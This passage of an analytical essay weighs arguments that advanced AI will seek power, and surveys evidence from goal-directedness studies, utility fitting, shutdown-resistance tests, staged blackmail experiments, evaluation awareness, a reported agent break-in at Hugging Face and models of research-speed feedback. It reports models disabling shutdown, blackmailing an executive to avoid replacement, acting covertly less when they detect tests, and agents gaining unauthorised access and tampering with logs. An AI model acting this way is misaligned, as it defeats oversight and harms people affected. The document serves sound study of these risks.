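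Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose position Y than position X if it could do everything in Y that it could do in X, and more. If Y extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose Y. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually get the same result as one that is destroyed by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because the agent can ignore it.

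Few real choices are this clear, since most actions open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney also proves that, without more information about an agent's goals, no ranking of positions by power can predict its choice in every case. His example has four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In position Y, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

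| Agent | Its utilities | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers position X because it wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers position Y because it wants the power to get the one good outcome. Until we know which kind of agent we have, we can't use instrumental convergence to predict which position it will choose.

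The prediction that agents will seek power becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent that maximises expected utility would find this attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt meant giving up a lot. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to that, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do.

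He leaves open how often gaining power means taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Conflict is more likely when agents want incompatible things and won't defer to each other. An AI system that can get more computing power by asking for it doesn't need to disempower anyone.

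### When the premise survives

These objections are mostly undercutting defeaters. They remove the support for a general law that nearly any goal leads to dangerous power-seeking, but they leave room for a conditional version of the premise. A simple calculation shows what the conditions are. Suppose an agent rates its prospects from 0 to 1. If it doesn't seek power, it expects a result worth u. If it tries, it succeeds with probability p and gets a result worth v, and failure leaves it with 0. The attempt also has a cost c, whether or not it succeeds. Seeking power is then worthwhile if

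p × v − c > u.

An agent that only has to deliver a quart of milk might have u = 0.99 and v = 1. Even if failure were the only downside, seeking power would make sense only with a better than 99% chance of success. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over the next century might have u = 0.1 and v = 0.9, and would need only about an 11% chance under the same assumption. A long-range goal gives the agent time to use the power it gains. The goal must also be hard to achieve by ordinary means, or the agent gains little from more power.

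If the cost rises to 0.2, the paperclip agent needs a 33% chance of success instead of 11%. The cost could come from the work involved, or from harm to people the agent cares about, which is Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank. If people detect the attempt and replace the agent, it may also lose everything it hoped to achieve. If failure left the agent no worse off and the cost was zero, any chance of success would make trying worthwhile.

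Greater capability would probably raise p, but it need not lower c. Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology at little cost. He replies that this assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. By the same reasoning, sceptics can't assume that the cost will be high, since an agent that did not mind harming people would not count the harm as a cost.

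The premise also need not hold for most goals. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. The strongest evidence against the conditional premise would come from systems that pursued long-range goals and consistently turned down realistic, easy opportunities to gain power when they believed nobody was watching. Shutdown experiments on current models test only part of this, because a model may resist being switched off just to finish its task.

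## What tests and incidents show about goals in present models

Researchers have also looked for goals in existing AI systems. They have measured how hard models work towards the goals people give them, fitted utility functions to models' choices, and watched what models do when someone tries to switch them off. All of this work faces the problem Shah raised about the coherence argument, which is that any behaviour fits some goal, so finding one that fits proves very little.

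### Measuring goal-directedness

One way round the problem is to ask how much assuming a goal improves predictions of what a system will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a number. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who assumes nothing about the mouse's goal gives each direction a probability of 50%. Someone who assumes that it wants the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can give 80% to the direction of the cheese. The score for each forecast is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

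- with no goal assumed, ln 0.5 = −0.69;
- with the goal assumed, 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its moves would be just as predictable from whether they led to the cheese.

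The measure avoids Shah's problem if researchers restrict the goals to outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and exclude the mouse's movements. If a goal could be about movements, every fully predictable system would get the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

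MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow's state as about next week's. Researchers therefore don't have to wait a week to find evidence of the longer goal. However, a system may work hard for a result tomorrow and have no goal about next week. A low goal-directedness score is also weak evidence that a system has no goals, because researchers may have measured the wrong outcomes, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

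Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and its score depends on which description the researcher chooses. Adding a second mouse makes measurement harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Looking inside a model for its goals doesn't solve the description problem, since a researcher still has to distinguish one goal from a slightly more detailed one.

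This objection does little to weaken step 1 of the risk argument, which requires only that goals best explain a system's behaviour, but it is more serious for the later steps. A system that aims to pass a test within the rules and one that aims to pass it by any means will behave identically until breaking the rules becomes useful. The danger depends on this difference in aims, and Rajcic and Søgaard think we can't measure distinctions that fine.

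### Do models use the abilities they have?

A system can also score badly because it lacks ability, however strongly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their measure is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could, and it could measure each block as often as it liked, with some error each time. In a separate task, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and they used its accuracy to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring ability should give 17 cm, and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random choice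 when it should have gained 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, which suggests that goal-directedness, as measured here, is a fairly stable property of a model.

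These results count against the idea that a capable model automatically uses its full ability to pursue its goal. But Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, on models that ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. They also tested only goals written into the prompt. A developer may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and such a background goal would lower its score on the block tasks. A model with a low score therefore isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but it may be pursuing another one.

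### Fitting utilities to choices

To find goals that nobody wrote into the prompt, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They treated the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that a model could sometimes choose differently when asked again. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

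P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The better such numbers predict the model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the apple, banana and cherry example. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The experiment suggests that some models have become like this, although the coherence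 theorems don't imply that they will.

Some of the preferences looked dangerous. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and larger models were more averse to future changes in their values. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave AI power without coercion, regardless of model size, but larger models were generally more opposed to coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues say their findings don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

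The preferences survived rewording, changes to the option labels and translation into seven languages, but changing the task around the question has a larger effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models similar choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes held, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated ten lives in one country as equal to one in another, a change of that size could turn the ten into about four or about 25. In a separate test of preferences between countries, the smallest model was the most stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context.

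Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, instead varied how desirable the options were. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with consistent values should choose an outcome at least as often when it becomes more desirable. The table gives the share of comparisons in which models never chose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one.

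| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest of the three models was less consistent than the middle one, so consistency didn't simply rise with size. But reasoning made all three more consistent, and developers increasingly train models to reason. This gives some support to Grace's idea that thinking pushes systems towards coherence. Still, none of the models came close to perfect consistency, though the test is strict and counts a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions as a failure.

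### Do stated preferences motivate anything?

Even perfectly consistent preferences would matter little if they affected only a model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences of seven models also affected their work. They first fitted utilities to some of each model's choices, and these utilities predicted about 94% of the rest. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without being told what the sponsor had promised.

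| Comparison | How often the first kind of prompt gave the better work |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they had said they preferred. They could have done better, since an instruction to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The prospect of helping a harmful cause did make their work worse, so they didn't ignore outcomes altogether. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this result may reflect that training rather than the models' own rankings.

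This undercuts the inference from consistent answers to goals that drive behaviour. However, the evidence is limited to short writing tasks with an imaginary sponsor, and a model may simply have learned to write equally well whatever the prize. Models may also have stable priorities that differ from the ones they state. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and inferred from those choices how the models traded one kind of error against another. The inferred priorities predicted later actions substantially better than the models' own statements did. Choices that have consequences are therefore better evidence of hidden goals than stated preferences are.

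### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that is pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models' failures look like the pursuit of a goal. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 8 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

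Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Part of the reason is that models reason longer about harder questions. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which differed little in accuracy.

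On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

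There is good reason to doubt this conclusion, because incoherence is a ratio and can rise while a system becomes more dependable. If a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 1 and 2, incoherence rises from 40% to 67% even though the variance halves. A catastrophe would depend on whether a system was reliable enough to carry out a harmful plan, which the ratio doesn't measure.

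The tasks also gave the models little reason to pursue anything except the right answer. A wrong answer to a chemistry question is usually just a mistake, and we can learn little from its randomness about what the same model would do if it could gain something by deceiving its developers. Varied actions can also serve a single goal, as when a burglar tries a different window each night. Hägele and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They believe the rewards in their tasks matched what people wanted, and they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve where rewards are badly specified, which is the situation the risk argument is about.

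Random errors can still make a long plan harder to carry out, especially when a mistake can't be undone. But systems can correct some of their errors. In the same study, averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. Relying on randomness for safety therefore means assuming that developers won't find ways to remove it, although they have strong commercial reasons to try.

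### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that some models interfered with attempts to switch them off. Partway through a series of simple mathematics problems, the models received a warning that their computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

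*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, proposes that the models resisted shutdown because they had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. This explanation is simpler than the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, which the behavior resembles. When the researchers reran the experiment and stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the models they tested stopped resisting. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist as before.

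This undercuts the claim that the original experiment revealed a drive to survive, but it doesn't remove every concern. A later version of Palisade's study covered more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, and found that some interfered even when explicitly instructed not to, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. The study also found that the rate depended on how clearly the prompt stated the instruction, where the instruction appeared and whether the prompt mentioned self-preservation.

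Such sensitivity to wording is hard to reconcile with a strong and stable wish to survive. But a model that disables its off switch to finish a task is still hard to control, and it would also fit Bostrom's argument, in which survival is only a means to other goals. The rerun shows that these models did not value survival above their instructions, but not whether a model more committed to its task would comply as readily.

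### Blackmail in staged workplaces

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports more alarming behaviour in experiments that gave 16 models from several developers access to email at imaginary companies. In the best-known scenario, a model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate the behaviour.

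These percentages don't measure how often models would blackmail people in real offices, because the scenario was written to make blackmail readily available and to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement. A language model trained on many stories might simply have continued this one in the expected way. The experiments do show that models from several developers could find a harmful means to an end without anyone suggesting it, and that their safety training did not reliably prevent them from using it. Some models also resorted to blackmail when nobody had given them a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the results.

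*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers became attached to the animals and reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Later analysis suggested that in many cases the apes were imitating or responding to their trainers. The paper argues that research on scheming has the same weaknesses: it relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and too readily describes models in terms of human motives.

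In the shutdown experiments, changing one instruction was enough to overturn the most natural reading of the results, which shows why controls matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeats the complaint a year later, describing the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. It also points out that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems improve, because a system with bad goals may find it useful to behave well. Better experiments would improve the evidence on scheming, but even perfect controls would not make good behaviour a reliable sign of good goals.

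### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on cybersecurity evaluations did real damage outside the tests. There were about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be isolated from the others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

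If METR is right, the incident is poor evidence of a long-range goal. Knowing how the scorer works helps an agent do well in the evaluation but has no obvious use afterwards. The agents' behaviour fits a simpler explanation, that they pursued the task much further than anyone had authorised. Tampering with the records fits this too, because an agent that wants a good score has reason to hide how it got it. A system with a longer plan would also have reason to hide its actions, so the tampering alone can't show which kind of goal the agents had. Attempts to keep access to other computers for use after the evaluation would have been much stronger evidence of a long-range goal.

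But the incident weakens the common reassurance that systems without long-range goals are less dangerous. Much of the danger in step 3 seemed to depend on such goals, yet these agents gained access and information that nobody had given them, to help with a task that would soon end. In the earlier calculation, seeking power can be worthwhile even for a modest, short-lived gain if the agent treats breaking the rules as only a small drawback. Limiting how far ahead a system's goals reach may therefore reduce the risk of a permanent takeover without preventing serious harm.

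The incident also avoids some objections to the staged experiments. Nobody wrote a story in which breaking into Hugging Face was the obvious next step, and the company was real. Coordination on this scale is hard to describe as a hot mess, even if many of the individual agents made random mistakes. But it is a single case, and the agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, where the developer often wants them to break into systems. Chan and colleagues present the incident as an illustration of how systems could escape containment, and it is better evidence for that than for any claim about what the agents ultimately valued.

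### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

If the next round of experiments found no blackmail and no resistance to shutdown, that would be weak evidence against the claim that models have dangerous goals, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. These figures are based on what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they would miss any case where it recognised a test without mentioning it.

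Models also behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In the same study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. After this training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test than when they believed they weren't, so some of the improvement may come from models getting better at recognising tests. Similarly, in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

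A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous goal. A safe model always passes a particular test, while a dangerous one always passes if it recognises the test and passes 30% of the time if it doesn't. The table shows the probability that the model is dangerous after it has passed.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Probability that a model that passed is dangerous |
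|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 7% |
| Half the time | 65% | 14% |
| Always | 100% | 20% |

If a dangerous model always recognised the test, passing it would be no evidence of safety. If the model sometimes didn't recognise the test, failing it would still be evidence of danger, because in this example a safe model never fails. In real tests, however, a model that recognises a staged scenario may treat it as fiction and play the villain, which would make a bad result weaker evidence of danger. Researchers therefore need to know how recognising a test affects each kind of behaviour before they can interpret either result.

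Three methods could make good behaviour stronger evidence than it is now, though none is certain to work. Researchers could make tests look more like ordinary work and study records of what models do in real use. They could also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test, instead of relying on what it writes.

The other difficulty is applying these results to future systems. The risk argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. How far a good result carries over depends on why the model behaved well. If it didn't resist shutdown because it couldn't work out how, a more capable successor might succeed. If it allowed the shutdown because training had given it a stable habit of putting shutdown instructions first, the result is more reassuring, although longer training on harder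 tasks could still weaken the habit.

The same caution applies to bad results. Palisade's figures for o3 don't predict what models will do in 2030, and developers can train against the failures that researchers find. A trend would be more informative than any single result. Suppose successive generations of models became better able to avoid shutdown, deceive people and break into other systems, but did these things less often in settings they took to be real. The claim that greater capability brings dangerous goals would then be harder to defend. A rise in such behaviour under the same conditions would support the risk argument, even if each incident, like the one at Hugging Face, began with an ordinary task.

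## How a feedback loop could speed up AI progress, and when it fades

We can't predict from tests on present models how soon much more capable ones will follow. The simplest reason to expect the acceleration in step 4 of the risk argument is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. Suppose a system is 50% better than its designers, and each system builds a successor 50% better than itself. Ten generations will then multiply the starting level by about 58.

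In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued against the idea behind this thesis. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but did not expect runaway growth in their intelligence afterwards. Chalmers had written that if machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and get something better. Walsh questioned this because being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself, and people still had to do that work.

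This objection has weakened since then. A speech recogniser can't do research, but current systems can do some. Chan and colleagues report that the best of them complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

Walsh also expected diminishing returns. Suppose the first redesign adds 50% to a system's starting level and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The system can improve forever without becoming more than twice as capable as it was at the start. More recently, the AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, according to the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion.

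All these predictions depend on how one measures intelligence. As Walsh points out, exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one, so "proportionate" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Economists make the question more precise by modelling something easier to measure, such as how much computing power software needs to reach a given level of performance.

### A model of the loop

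Let A be the level of a developer's software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, which economists first applied to ordinary innovation, A improves at a rate proportional to

L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>,

where L is the amount of research labour. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>.

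The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only 1.52 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A divides the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 1.32.

While people do all the research, better software doesn't increase L, and growth slows unless developers keep hiring. Under full automation, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with A if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. r is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research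 effort doubles.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of A doubles the automated workforce, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.52, while harder ideas slow it by a factor of 1.32. Progress becomes 1.15 times as fast overall, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8. Harder ideas then slow progress by a factor of 1.68, which outweighs the effect of the larger workforce, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

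| Doubling of A | Months it takes if r = 1.5 | Months it takes if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Tenth | 1.7 | 15.3 |
| All ten together | 35 | 100 |

With r at 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first, or just under four years. No physical system can double without limit, so the formula must fail at some point, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1. We can use the model to work out whether progress would speed up, but not where it would stop.

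Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much researcher time as the last, but less calendar time because twice as many researchers are working on it. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 2.22 times as much researcher time, so it takes longer than the last even with the larger workforce. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even though further improvements require more work.

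The proportionality thesis doesn't settle which case we are in. If the ability to design systems means the amount of research a system can do, the thesis is true in both cases, including the one where progress fades. If it means the improvement that the research produces, the thesis holds only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, which is the point in dispute.

### What a single jump could do

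Full automation would also change the loop's starting speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI has for running models could generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all of those chips for research.

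Such a jump could matter even if r is below 1. Suppose automation immediately made research ten times as fast, with r at 0.8 and a previous doubling time of six months. The first doubling would take about 18 days, and each later one would take 1.11 times as long as the last. Software would double about eleven times in the first year, compared with twice at the old pace. These figures are only an illustration, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could make the jump much smaller. But they show that evidence for an r below 1 would rebut the claim that progress will keep accelerating, while leaving open the possibility that several years of progress could happen in one.

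### While people still do part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop before full automation using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

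direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

In the example with β = 0.4, the direct effect is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.4%. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so growth slows unless developers add people or chips. If AI later takes over more of the research and that speedup rises to 0.9%, the total becomes 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05, and progress accelerates even though people still do some of the work.

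Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold at 15% more research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by 6.5 points, so each point must add 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Their 9% figure for the actual gain comes from Anthropic engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive after models had gained sixteen points, since 9% per point compounds to roughly a factor of four over sixteen points.

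Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain is closer to that range, each point has added only 2% to 4%, and the effect would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the threshold. The futurist Ramez Naam did his own calculation in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and similarly estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

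However, the 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest models may add more than earlier ones did. If each of the first eight of the sixteen points had raised productivity by only 1%, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by more than 15% to reach a factor of four. The average could then be below the threshold while the current figure was above it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

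A loop that crosses the threshold may also fall back below it, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI is improving something that has little room to get better. For example, if the programs that run a model's calculations on a chip are 50% efficient, AI can at most double their efficiency. It could also happen if AI speeds up only one of two necessary processes. If each takes 50 hours, making one ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it a hundred times faster cuts the total only to 50.5.

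Progress could also accelerate more in AI research than elsewhere, because optimising an algorithm gives quicker, clearer feedback than many other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider an acceleration in narrow skills more likely in the near term than one in broad, economically valuable skills. A narrow acceleration would weaken step 4 of the risk argument less for dangers that involve hacking or other software work, which is also easy to check, than for dangers that depend on slow experiments or on persuading institutions.

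### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the history of human research. If software and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of the workforce. For example, if software doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an early study of idea production, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2024, as evidence that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration without some further feedback loop. In the model above, this means that β is greater than 0. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automated researchers could provide that loop. They compared growth in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. According to Forethought's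 summary, software had probably grown faster, which would put r above 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and measured labour by the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are much wider. They are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a loop that fades.

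Counting a subfield's authors can also give a wrong estimate of r. The subfield may benefit from work in neighbouring fields, and if those fields grow at a different rate, the estimate will be wrong in a direction that is hard to predict.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. But the data are also compatible with r = 0.73 and the same λ, in which case the first doubling would take 4.5 months and the next three about 6, 9 and 13.

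A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though larger teams usually duplicate more work. λ may be this high because something else was growing along with the workforce.

### Why rising computing power confounds the estimates

Developers had far more computing power each year while researchers were collecting these data. If researchers ignore this growth when they estimate r, they may credit software research with gains that came from the chips. Some software improvements also help more when developers train with more computing power. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains otherwise. They conclude that this confounding would make r look higher than it would be if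 computing power stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of computing power has no effect. With computing power at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing. Someone who had only seen algorithms and computing power grow together might never have noticed the limit.

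They also offer a possible reply. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were increasing computing power and looking for algorithms to suit it. If developers had been short of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms, so the limit could partly reflect what they chose to work on.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast software efficiency is growing. If research inputs triple each year, these estimates imply very different returns to research. Unlike the workforce in the model of full automation, these inputs include chips for experiments.

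| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training, another estimate) | 1.0 |
| 10 times (the whole development process) | 2.1 |

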